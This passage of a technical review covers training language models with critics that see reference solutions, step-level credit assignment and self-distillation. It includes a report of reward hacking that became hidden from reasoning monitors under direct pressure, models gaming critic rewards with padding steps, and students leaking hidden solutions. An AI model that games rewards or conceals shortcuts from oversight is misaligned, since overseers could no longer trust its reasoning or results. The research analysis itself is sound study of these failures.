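| A critique that had spoiled a right answer, where one existed | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the instruction-following tasks, reusing one randomly chosen critique produced 83% of the gain from separate critiques. Even a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one helped nearly as much. These critiques probably reminded the solver of requirements that any attempt could miss. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the critiques' text, because the solver got a second try only when it received a critique. On the science questions, reusing one critique produced only about half the gain, which suggests that fitting the critique to the attempt mattered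 more there.

A critique can also give away the answer, as a replacement step can in a rerun. A critic that can't see the reference answer may still work it out and pass it on, and the repair reward encourages this. When preparing their warm-up data, Tang and colleagues used rules to remove critiques that risked leaking the solution, but the later rewards don't penalize leaks. A developer could discard critiques that contain the final answer, as *InT* does with replacement steps, but this filter would miss a critique that gives every calculation except the last.

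Jin and colleagues keep a critique for training only if the revision that follows it is correct and the critique passes a separate test of whether it is relevant and useful as guidance. They add this test because a correct revision may follow a critique that did not cause the improvement. The test should remove vague or unrelated critiques, but a false diagnosis that is specific and plausible could still pass.

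Xu and colleagues reward a solver with 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and subtract 1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one and 0.1 for failing to correct a wrong one. This discourages the solver from changing its answer whenever someone objects. Similarly penalizing critics when their objections spoil a right answer would discourage them from inventing errors in sound solutions, but it wouldn't discourage them from blaming the wrong step in a flawed solution.

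A developer could remove the credit for fresh attempts by subtracting the success rate after an uninformative critique, such as "This is wrong, try again." Such a critique resembles the placebo that Canale and Soulis used in their reruns. In the notebook problem, a critique that merely prompted a fresh start would then earn nothing instead of 0.60. Subtraction would make leaks relatively more rewarding, so the developer would also need a leak filter. The developer would still need a rerun test of the blamed step to confirm the diagnosis.

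### Training on what a model writes

Rewarding steps directly avoids the uncertainty about revisions. But if the reward depends on how the steps are worded, a solver can increase its reward either by reasoning better or by leaving out sentences that a critic would mark down. In the notebook problem, the solver could omit the false remark about 75 euros without getting any better at arithmetic.

Google saw a change of this kind in a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google looked for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to its reward instead of doing the task as intended. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose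 from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, and the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. The 61% fall in hacking-related terms would then greatly overstate the improvement. This calculation is approximate because the solution features are only signs of hacking, but they provide no evidence that the model took fewer shortcuts.

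Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The same risk applies to step rewards from a critic that has the reference solution, because the critic also judges written text. Google could detect the problem because it examined the solutions separately from the reasoning. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and might have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

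## Training on step-level blame from a critic that has the outcome

A developer can use a critic that has the reference answer to reward or penalise individual steps of an attempt. These methods usually start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has a model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same score, so it discourages the sound steps of a failed attempt as much as the step that caused the failure. A critic can correct this only if it identifies the faulty steps accurately, yet some methods train on its judgments without testing them.

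### Verdicts used without a check

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a critic of 70 or 72 billion parameters. The critic receives the reference solution and the attempt, divided into numbered steps. It first decides whether the attempt is correct, and lists the wrong steps only if it isn't. The reward for a step is

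2 × (final answer right) − 1 × (critic listed the step),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. In the main experiments the critic wrote four critiques of each attempt, and a vote among them decided which steps to penalise.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.0% on seven tests of mathematics and general reasoning when trained with the best version of CAPO, compared with 34.5% with GRPO. The gains for three smaller models were 1.0 to 2.9 points. GRPO was a weak baseline for the 7B model, because it did not improve on the model's original 34.7%.

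The reference solution made little difference to these results. When Xie and colleagues trained the 7B model with a critic that didn't have the solution, the overall average was 37.9%, compared with 38.0% when the critic had it. Mathematics scores were slightly higher with the solution and general reasoning scores slightly lower. A critic ten times the size of the solver may find many of the solver's errors without the solution. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reference solution can also confuse the critic when the solver has used a different approach.

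They judge the critic mainly by how well the trained model performs, which doesn't show whether it blamed the right steps. In one example they give, it blamed the wrong ones. The problem is to find the v for which (−21 − √301)/10 is a root of 5x² + 21x + v. The attempt contains two mistakes. Step 3 turns a plus sign into a minus, and step 8 adds a fraction over 10 to a fraction over 100 as if the denominators were the same. The critic missed both mistakes and blamed steps 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11, which follow correctly from the steps before them, although its instructions said not to blame a step merely for using an earlier wrong result. Its explanation places the sign error in step 5, but its proposed correction is algebraically identical to what the solver wrote there.

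One example can't establish an error rate, but it shows what a wrong verdict would do in training. In a failed attempt, the steps the critic lists receive −1 and the others receive 0. CAPO then subtracts the group's average. If some attempts at the problem succeeded, that average is usually positive, so training still discourages step 3, though less than the steps after it. If every attempt failed, the average is negative, so any step the critic missed receives positive credit. CAPO would then encourage the sign error, whereas GRPO would get no training signal from such a group.

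The solver can also learn to get more reward from the critic without getting better at solving problems. When Xie and colleagues raised the penalty for a listed step from 1 to 5, a 1.5B model's average fell from 29.4% to 27.4%, while its answers grew longer and its reward per token rose. They think the model had learned to write many simple, correct steps that did not lead to the answer.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, used a similar critic for agents that search Wikipedia up to four times before answering a question. The critic is about the same size as the agent. It reads the whole run alongside the reference answer and labels each search good or bad. The good searches in a run share one point of credit equally, so each receives

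0.25 × its share + 0.75 × the run's GRPO score.

A bad search gets no share, but the method doesn't penalise it further. A 7B agent trained this way gave exactly the right answer to 38.4% of questions, averaged over four test sets. The score was 36.6% when the critic did not have the answer and 35.3% without a critic.

The 1.8-point gain from giving the critic the answer is weak evidence that the answer improved its verdicts. Most of the gain came from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, where the score rose from 41.6% to 47.2%, or about seven questions. The average gain on the other three sets was 0.5 points. When a larger critic had the answer, the Bamboogle score was 40.8%, the same as with no critic. Some of the critic's overall benefit may also come from steadier training, since a run that used only outcomes collapsed after about 400 steps and the critic's credit prevented this.

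Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared the labels with people's judgements on 20 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time. The 7B critic agreed less often, about as often as an estimate based on ten continuations from each search. Both the critic and the people judged whether a search was useful, not whether it caused a failure. In one run, an agent had to say whether Lloyd Corrigan or Percy Adlon began working in films first. It repeated searches it no longer needed and still gave the right answer. Penalising such searches makes an agent more efficient, but doesn't require diagnosing why other runs fail.

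### A replacement written with the solution at hand

In *InT*, the critic also replaces the step it blames. The critic is the solver itself, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, given the reference solution. It looks for the first serious error that the attempt never recovers from. The solver then continues from the replacement step without seeing the reference solution. *InT* tests this on 334 olympiad-level problems, each of which the model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts.

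| What the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.0984% | 40 |
| The attempt up to and including the blamed step | 0.0713% | 29 |
| The attempt up to the blamed step, which the model redrew | 0.0726% | 31 |
| A replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
| A replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |

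Some of these figures are inconsistent. *InT* reports 32 continuations per problem, but solving 29 problems would then require a success rate of at least 0.27%. The rates and counts in the first three rows roughly agree if there were 128 continuations per problem, which would mean about 30 successes in each of the second and third rows. Either way, keeping the blamed step and redrawing it differ by less than one success. The successes are too few to rule out that redrawing raises the rate by half, but they do rule out anything close to the 22-fold rise that came with the replacement.

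Replacements written with the reference solution succeeded nine times as often as those written without it, so the reference clearly helped. It is less clear whether it helped by identifying the cause of the failure. The solver's success rate was about 0.07% both just before and just after the blamed step. If that step had ruined a promising attempt, the rate should have been noticeably higher before it. For this solver, the attempts were already almost hopeless by the time they reached the blamed step.

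The critic may still have blamed the right steps, because redrawing a step can't reveal a mistake that the solver makes every time. Such mistakes are likely to be common here, since the researchers chose problems that the solver kept failing. But if redrawing the step doesn't help, the gain may come from information in the replacement, regardless of which step it replaces.

The critic's instructions encourage it to supply that information. It has to sketch the next steps towards the solution, then check that the replacement includes every key insight needed to solve the problem but not the exact answer. The researchers discarded the few replacements that contained it.

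A replacement can pass this filter and still give away nearly the whole solution. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an integer sequence that never settles into a repeating pattern. The answer is 2,026, but the solver wrongly argued that the number must be infinite. The critic identified this false claim, and its replacement cited the Fibonacci word, a known sequence with "exactly k + 1 distinct blocks of length k". The solver then only had to add 1 to 2,025. The diagnosis was sound, but the replacement would probably have helped just as much at almost any earlier step.

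To separate the diagnosis from the information, an experiment would have to vary them independently. *InT* gave the critic the solution for both tasks or for neither:

| How the critic chose the step | Replacement written with the solution | Replacement written without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the solution | 1.56% | not tested |
| Without the solution | not tested | 0.171% |
| At random | not tested | not tested |

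The most useful missing test would replace a randomly chosen step with one written with access to the solution. If these replacements succeeded about 1.56% of the time, access to the solution would explain the gain. If they succeeded much less often, choosing the right step would matter too.

A comparison with hints comes closest to this test. For 176 of the hardest problems, the researchers gave the solver part of the opening third of the reference solution and had it redraw the blamed step. This succeeded 2.38% of the time, compared with 3.05% for replacing the step and 4.62% for doing both. The hint was unrelated to the error in the attempt, yet it did almost as well as the replacement. The comparison was also unfavourable to hints, because the solver had already failed each problem 16 times with one. This suggests that much of the replacement's benefit comes from the information in it.

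An earlier experiment in the same paper appears to favour the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the blamed step caused the failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as the critic for a 1.7B solver on 235 problems that the solver had failed 32 times. The solver succeeded 0.97% of the time when it started again, 2.37% when it redrew from the blamed step, and 3.72% when it continued from a replacement for that step. The researchers attribute the increase from 0.97% to 2.37% to finding the mistake. But redrawing also keeps the steps before the blamed one, so the increase could simply mean that those steps were worth keeping. To show that the blamed step caused the failure, the researchers would also need the success rate when the solver continues from just after that step, which they don't report for these problems.

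*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives better evidence that choosing the step is useful. The solver returns to a step in an attempt, tries several new continuations and learns from their results. In one version the step is random, while in the other the solver chooses it by looking for the error in a failed attempt. The second version did consistently better across models and reasoning tests. Neither version had a reference solution, so information leaked from one can't explain the difference. This shows that a model given only the fact that it failed can choose a step well enough to improve training, but not that seeing a reference solution would help it choose better.

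### What training on replacements added

*InT* trains the solver to imitate the attempt up to the blamed step, followed by the replacement. The researchers kept a replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations reached the right answer, which left 1,076 of 4,048 problems. In a smaller experiment on 235 problems, this filter raised the trained model's success rate from 5.06% to 7.71%.

The filter tests whether the repair can work but not whether the critic blamed the right step, so it would keep a helpful insight inserted in the wrong place. If the critic blames a step after the real mistake, the solver would learn to imitate the mistake, because the steps before the blamed one are treated as correct. The physics monitors of Yeadon and colleagues blamed a step after the first error more often when they had the certified answer.

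After this imitation stage, the researchers trained the model further with GRPO and compared it with models prepared in other ways:

| Preparation before GRPO | Average on four test benchmarks | Score on the training problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Imitating complete rewrites of failed attempts | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| Imitating replacement steps | 34.9 | 28.8 |

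The untrained model averaged 25.1 on the same benchmarks. *InT* reports a larger advantage over plain GRPO, 33.7 to 28.3, but those averages include the training problems. On the test benchmarks alone, the advantage is 3.0 points. The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, compares its method with the untrained model, and GRPO alone gained almost 12 points.

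The solver also had the reference solution when it wrote the complete rewrites, and training on them was worse than no preparation. This fits the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that reasoning written with the answer can make poor training material. A replacement step is usually under 200 tokens in an attempt of about 7,000, so nearly all of the text is still what the solver would write unaided. That may be the method's main advantage. The researchers didn't train a model on replacements placed at random steps, so we can't tell from their results how much the diagnosis contributed.

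### Measuring a segment before crediting it

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a judge only to decide where to look. Their method, PROVER, applies to tasks where between one and three of an agent's eight attempts succeed:

1. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reads one successful attempt and can search the failed ones. It proposes a segment of up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
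2. The agent continues eight times from the state just before the segment and eight times from the state just after it.
3. The program subtracts the first success rate from the second.
4. If the result is positive, the program adds it to the GRPO score of every turn in the segment. Otherwise the score stays as it was.

This is the success-rate drop with its sign reversed, measured over a few turns instead of one step. Jung and colleagues tested the method on a household text game, a simulated online shop and questions that require searches. These are average success rates across the three:

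| Training method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with extra attempts to match PROVER's | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| CriticSearch | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The gains over GRPO are 9.91% and 7.12% in relative terms, or 5.4 and 4.3 percentage points. Extra attempts alone did not help, so the gains must come from how PROVER used them. The reported spread comes from evaluating each trained model three times, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if Jung and colleagues repeated the training.

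PROVER beat CriticSearch in five of the six combinations of model and task, with the same language model behind both. The check may not explain this result, because the methods differ in other ways. CriticSearch labels actions throughout successful and failed attempts, while PROVER credits one short segment of a success. Jung and colleagues did not run the cleaner test of rewarding the segments that PROVER's judge proposes without measuring them first.

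They did run the opposite test, putting random segments through the same check. The 4B model then averaged 59.7%, slightly below GRPO, so the check is not enough without the judge's choice of segment. The judge has to know the outcomes to make that choice, because it looks for something the successful attempt did that the failed ones did not.

Jung and colleagues report the check's pass rate only for the search questions. There, 62.5% of the default judge's proposals passed, meaning they had a positive measured effect. Only 19.5% of random segments passed, even though they were about twice as long on average. The judge was clearly better than chance at finding segments that help, but without the check, the other 37.5% of its proposals would have earned credit they didn't deserve.

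Some useless segments will still pass. With eight continuations on each side, a segment that has no effect will appear to help about 40% of the time if the agent's success rate is 50%, and 32% if it is 10%. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only positive results biases the credit upwards. The harm is probably limited, because at a success rate of 50% a useless segment would receive about 0.1 in credit on average, on top of the 0.63 to 0.88 that GRPO already gives each turn of the successful attempt.

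The check also takes fairly little compute, because PROVER tests only one segment per task. The 4B agent generated 2% to 17% more text than with GRPO, depending on the task. Each training step on the search questions took 2.25 minutes instead of 1.39.

### Why failures are harder to check

PROVER credits segments of successful attempts but never blames a particular step of a failed one. Every turn of a failed attempt keeps the same GRPO penalty, which prevents false diagnoses from increasing it but also prevents correct ones from directing it to the right step.

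*TrajEvolve* (2026) has a similar limit. It deletes a step from a successful run, replays the rest, and counts the step as redundant if the run still succeeds. This check doesn't apply to failed runs, presumably because deleting a step from a failed run usually leaves it failing. Instead, the method trains a classifier on the checked steps and uses it to find the first error in failed runs. The replays don't confirm that the classifier is right about those errors.

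In *My FAULT* (2026), an agent diagnoses its own failed runs, and training penalises the steps it blames. The most heavily penalised step matched another model's choice of decisive error in 82 of 300 failed runs. The agent's ranking of steps agreed with the other model's choices much better than a random ranking did, but this measures agreement between two models' interpretations of a record. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, recommends treating credit based on a model's substitutions as a proxy unless someone has calibrated it by restoring the original state.

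A developer could apply PROVER's check to failures by having the solver continue from just before and just after the blamed step, and penalising the step only if the success rate falls. The first table in *InT* gives both rates, 0.0726% and 0.0713%. On those problems, eight continuations from each point would almost always produce no successes, so the check would reject the critic's blame whether or not it was correct.

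PROVER avoids this by skipping tasks on which every attempt failed. But on those tasks GRPO provides no training signal, and a reference solution would help most. To check blame on them, a developer would have to supply a correct step from outside those attempts, as Canale and Soulis did in their reruns, and limit how much of the solution that step reveals.

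## Training a model to imitate a copy of itself that can see the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model that can see the solution predicts each word of the model's attempt, and the model learns to make the same predictions without the solution. This can provide a training signal even when every attempt at a problem fails, and nobody has to choose a step to blame.

### Criticism as a set of probabilities

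*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) applied the method to mathematics problems with worked solutions. It calls the model in training the student. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, with the solution added to its prompt. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student reads the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the solution and the attempt. At each position in the attempt, it predicts the next token from the student's text so far.
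3. A program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at every position.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss for an attempt of T tokens is

(1/T) Σ D(teacher's next token | problem, solution, text so far ‖ student's next token | problem, text so far),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives token v the probability P(v) and the student gives it S(v), then

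D = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / S(v)),

added up over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

In the notebook problem, suppose the student has written "The bill gives" and is about to write either 5p or 3p. The student gives "5" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4. The teacher can see 3p + 5n in the solution, so it gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at this position is about 0.55, and training makes the student more likely to write 3p. Where the teacher's probabilities are close to the student's, the divergence is close to zero and training changes little.

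These numbers amount to an outcome-aware critique. They show where the teacher's predictions differ from the attempt and what it would have predicted instead, but they include no reasons that a reader could check. The teacher writes nothing, and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* describes it as doing "rationalization implicitly", whereas STaR had the model write out its rationalizations. The risk is still similar. In step 4, the teacher might give a high probability to "n = 6" because that is the solution's answer, even though the false equation in step 3 leads to eight. The student would then learn to write an answer that contradicts its own working.

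The method became popular because it needs little generated text. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review by Robert and Qader (2026), reports that the method matched GRPO on mathematics with one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens.

### Learning from error messages

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a version called SDPO for tasks that produce feedback. Its teacher sees the error message from a failed program, a successful attempt by the student at the same problem, or both. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher disagrees with the student mainly on the few tokens that set the end of the list, although the feedback doesn't mention them.

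Hübotter and colleagues argue that a model can often find its own mistake once it has the feedback. On 131 recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the teacher saw only successful attempts, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. GRPO was ahead in three of those ten comparisons, including biology for both models.

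Some of the gain doesn't depend on finding the mistake. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's judgements into one score for the whole attempt, SDPO still beat GRPO. Separate judgements for each token did better again, so the location of the disagreement seems to help too. What the teacher saw also mattered:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Accuracy of the trained student |
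|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus a copy of the student's attempt in the prompt | 44.5% |

In the last row, adding the student's attempt to the teacher's prompt biased the teacher towards what the student had written. This is surprising because a critic normally needs to read the attempt, but the teacher already receives it as the text it scores, so the prompt only added a second copy.

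SDPO also depends on a strong model. It beat GRPO by a large margin on the bigger Qwen3 models and slightly on the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8B model. A weak model apparently can't work out from an error message what it should have written, so its judgements as a teacher are unreliable.

### What a teacher with the solution can do

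In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) audited the version that uses worked solutions, with Qwen3 models of three sizes. They first tested the teacher by having it write answers. The hard problems in the table are those the model had failed in all 12 attempts. For the recovery test, they cut off 50 failed attempts just after an error and had the teacher continue.

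| Test of the teacher | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, without the solution | 2.93% | 1.14% | 0.00% |
| Hard problems, with the solution | 40.54% | 64.20% | 58.57% |
| Recovery after an error, without the solution | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Recovery after an error, with the solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Giving the teacher a solution to a different problem hardly helped on the hard problems and made recovery worse, so the teacher was using the content of the solution to the actual problem. But much of this was copying. In a third of the improvements on hard problems, the teacher closely reproduced the given solution, and judges considered fewer than half of the improvements to be self-contained derivations.

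The teacher can recover from an error without finding it, by ignoring the attempt and following the solution. Qiu and Agarwal therefore took 200 attempts per model, cut each one before and after its first error, and asked the teacher whether the work so far was correct. When the teacher could see the solution, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the versions that contained an error. The 4B and 8B models flagged more of them without the solution. Up to a fifth of the responses were unreadable and counted as wrong. If these were spread evenly, the teacher would still have caught no more than about a third of the errors.

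The physics monitors were much better at flagging wrong solutions once they had the certified answer, but they could compare it with the final answer in the trace, which an attempt cut off in the middle doesn't have. The models here are also much smaller, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that having the solution helps less with checking the steps than with checking the final answer.

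A teacher's probabilities might still reflect an error that the teacher doesn't report when asked. Qiu and Agarwal tested whether the teacher disagreed more with incorrect attempts than with correct attempts at the same problems. In most settings, the amount of disagreement distinguished the two hardly better than chance.

They also tested whether the teacher could choose between continuations. The student wrote four short continuations from a point just before an error, and the teacher's probabilities determined which one to use. Compared with using the continuation to which the student gave the highest probability, this raised later success by 5.7 points for the 1.7B model. It made no reliable difference for the larger models.

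An average over hundreds of tokens is a coarse measure, as Qiu and Agarwal acknowledge, and could hide a few useful corrections. Such corrections seem to exist. At 135 positions in the 4B model's attempts, always choosing the better of the student's and teacher's preferred tokens would have raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points. But a critic trained to make that choice did no better than chance.

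### Removing the solution from the teacher

Qiu and Agarwal tested what the solution contributed to training by training more students with a teacher that saw only the problem, keeping everything else the same. On five recent competition exams, these students scored higher than the ones whose teacher had the solution, by 1.36 points at 1.7B, 15.21 at 4B and 8.60 at 8B, though the interval for the 1.7B difference includes zero. The students whose teacher had the solution were one to two points ahead after 20 training steps, but had fallen behind by step 100.

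A teacher with the same weights and the same prompt as its student would make identical predictions, so the student would learn nothing. The two differed in this experiment because Qwen3's setting for writing a separate block of reasoning before answering was on for the teacher and off for the student. Qiu and Agarwal attribute the gains to this setting and call the effect "reasoning arbitrage", because the student learns to answer more as it already could with the setting on.

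Two other results support this explanation. The standard method produced no lasting improvement when the teacher, the student's attempts and the final test all used the same thinking setting. The large gains also appeared only when students were tested on the exams with thinking off; with thinking on, the differences between the two kinds of teacher were small and mixed. The mechanism is unclear, because the teacher doesn't write out thoughts before it scores an attempt, and the setting only changes what it predicts will come next.

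Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* and tested the students with thinking on. Qwen3-1.7B improved by 1.8 points with a teacher that saw only the problem, 1.7 points with one that saw the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 points with one that saw a polished solution. The difference between the polished-solution and problem-only teachers was not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested. For SmolLM3-3B, a complete reasoning trace added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end every version scored below the untrained model.

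Zhang and colleagues also found that, with thinking off, Qwen students scored 10.8 points lower when their teacher had seen the complete trace than when it had seen only the problem.

Qiu and Agarwal also tried a more explicit form of correction, similar to the replacement steps in *InT*. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher used the instruction and the solution to write a correction, and the student trained on the corrections that led to the right answer. The student got better at predicting such corrections but no better at recovering from errors in its own work. The test could have missed a modest benefit, because it had only 25 held-out questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the models already answered about nine in ten correctly.

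### Why the student can learn to jump to answers

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, argue that the method has a built-in flaw, because the teacher's predictions depend on a solution that the student will never see. They show that

loss = loss against the teacher's average predictions + I(next token; solution | problem, text so far).

The average is over all the solutions the teacher might have been given for the problem. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the solution reduces uncertainty about the teacher's next token when the problem and the text so far are already known.

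The notebook problem has at least two good solutions. One begins "Let p be the pens", and another begins "Suppose all fourteen items are pens". In the second, the pens would cost 42 euros, and each notebook costs 2 euros more than a pen, so the remaining 12 euros must come from six notebooks. If both solutions are equally common and the teacher always follows the one it has, the student, which sees neither, can do no better than to give each opening a probability of one half. Its loss at that position is then log 2, or about 0.69, however capable it is.

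When I is greater than zero, the student can't fully match the teacher by reasoning from the problem alone. It can lower its loss further only by memorizing which solution goes with which training problem. If the teacher tends to state the answer early, the student may also learn to guess an answer before working it out, much as models trained on answer-conditioned solutions did in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

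The equation alone doesn't prove that this will happen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term is constant, so it doesn't change the average training update. But they argue that individual updates still push the student towards particular solutions, and that these pushes dominate once the student has learned what it legitimately can. The condition also doesn't distinguish harmful information from helpful information. A teacher that made the same predictions whatever solution it had would satisfy I = 0, but the student would then learn nothing from the solution.

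There is direct evidence of leakage, though. After this training, one of Yang and colleagues' models wrote "the reference solution says 'No'" while answering a question for which it had no reference solution. Such remarks became more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) traced similar remarks to the teacher. They found positions where the teacher strongly disagreed with the student and had the teacher continue from there for up to 16 tokens, including the student's own. The continuations contained 507 references to the hidden solution, which was a diagram, and only 64 phrases that suggested a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily."

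In another test by Du and colleagues, giving the teacher the complete solution raised the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts from 76.4% to 95.9%. A plan and a list of subproblems each raised it to about 99%. But students of these three teachers scored 56%, 56% and 63% on a competition exam, compared with 66% for the baseline. The exam has only thirty questions, so the difference between 63% and 66% is about one question.

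### Giving the teacher less

Most of the proposed remedies limit what the teacher sees. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that later methods kept showing the teacher the complete solution without justifying it. Its own method adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees as training proceeds, and a review by Robert and Qader reports gains of 0.95 to 2.33 points. The review also suggests a general rule, borrowed from robotics, that giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student could work it out at test time. For example, a driving model can learn from a teacher that has an exact map of the scene, because the student can recover much of that information from its camera.

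Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, repeatedly hide random parts of a solution and average the resulting teachers, which approximates the average in Yang and colleagues' equation. Du and colleagues show the teacher only the parts of the solution that the student's attempt has already reached, plus the next steps. Robert and Qader also describe two direct comparisons of teacher inputs. In one, Kara and Ersoy give the teacher a critique that copies the student's correct steps and rewrites only the wrong ones. In the other, Yu and colleagues compare hints with final answers, using a stronger model as the teacher.

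| What the teacher saw | Result | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution with random parts hidden | 67.7% | 62.7% with the complete solution | Liu and colleagues |
| Solution up to the student's next steps | 72.5% | 65.8% with the complete solution | Du and colleagues |
| Critique that rewrites only wrong steps | +5.27 points | Complete solution | Kara and Ersoy |
| Hints for each step | 71.3% | 63.0% with no extra information | Yu and colleagues |
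| Final answer only | 59.5% | 63.0% with no extra information | Yu and colleagues |

The first three results compare a remedy with the complete solution, which Qiu and Agarwal found could be worse than no solution. A remedy could therefore do better just by being less harmful. This matters most for Kara and Ersoy, whose result seems to favour an accurate critique. Zhang and colleagues list their method among those that pair a thinking teacher with a student that answers directly, so a teacher with only the problem might also have beaten the complete solution. The results for hints include a comparison without extra information, but a teacher stronger than its student offers more than the hints.

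Another approach is to trust the teacher less. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, replace the teacher's probabilities with a blend,

target ∝ teacher^(1 − α) × student^α,

where α rises as the two disagree more. This beat both SDPO and GRPO on science questions. It treats strong disagreement as a sign of leakage, but a teacher that has found a real mistake should also disagree strongly there. Du and colleagues instead measure how surprising the student finds the teacher's continuation, and give the most weight to moderately surprising ones. In their check of 15,043 continuations, 91% of the most surprising ones contained leaked information.

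Yang and colleagues use the final result to determine whether an attempt is encouraged or discouraged, and use the teacher only to adjust how much each token counts. On five tests with images, their method averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for standard self-distillation. The teacher could change a token's weight by at most 10% at the start, and its influence fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. A gain of more than two points is surprising for such a small adjustment, so the result needs to be replicated.

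*Le Critique* (2026) uses the hidden information only to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, without training the student to imitate a teacher. The estimate makes the training signal less noisy. Under conditions given in the paper, this method does not change which behaviour is best, whereas imitating an informed teacher changes what the student is trained to do.

### Where the feedback itself helps

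Giving the teacher and the student the same thinking setting rules out Qiu and Agarwal's alternative explanation, because the two models then differ only in whether they see the solution. They ran this test with thinking on for both models. Standard self-distillation ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below the untrained model, while Purified OPSD, a method by Shen and colleagues, ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. Purified OPSD gives a third copy of the model the solution without the problem, to estimate which of the teacher's preferences come from the solution alone, and then discounts those preferences. The gains are small, but they are good evidence that a worked solution can improve a student's reasoning on new problems.

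SDPO provides evidence that error messages help even without a solution. Hübotter and colleagues chose programming problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained it on one problem at a time. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts to find a solution as either repeated sampling or a conversation in which the model could read its earlier errors. Training on the feedback therefore helped more than only putting it in the prompt.

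In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model revise its attempt after a written critique, then train it to produce the better version on the first try. They compare each revision's reward with the average for first attempts instead of the average for revisions. If critiques led to a correct revision 95% of the time, all eight revisions in a group would be correct about two-thirds of the time, and comparing their rewards with one another would then provide no training signal. In a second method, the model learns to predict the critique. Both methods beat standard training on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Ordinary training on the whole exchange improved the revisions but barely changed the first attempts. As with repair rewards, these gains don't show that the critiques were accurate.

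Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of information an agent can learn from in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They changed a household text game so that completing a task revealed a key, and the program checked only the key. An untrained 4B model succeeded 98.1% of the time with the key in its prompt, but it learned nothing when trained with a teacher that saw only the key. It did learn when the teacher saw a successful run of the same task, even if that run ended with a wrong key. When the teacher saw a successful run of a different task with the right key, the student scored 45.0%, about half its score with a run of the same task. The student had no thinking mode, so the improvement must have come from what the teacher saw.

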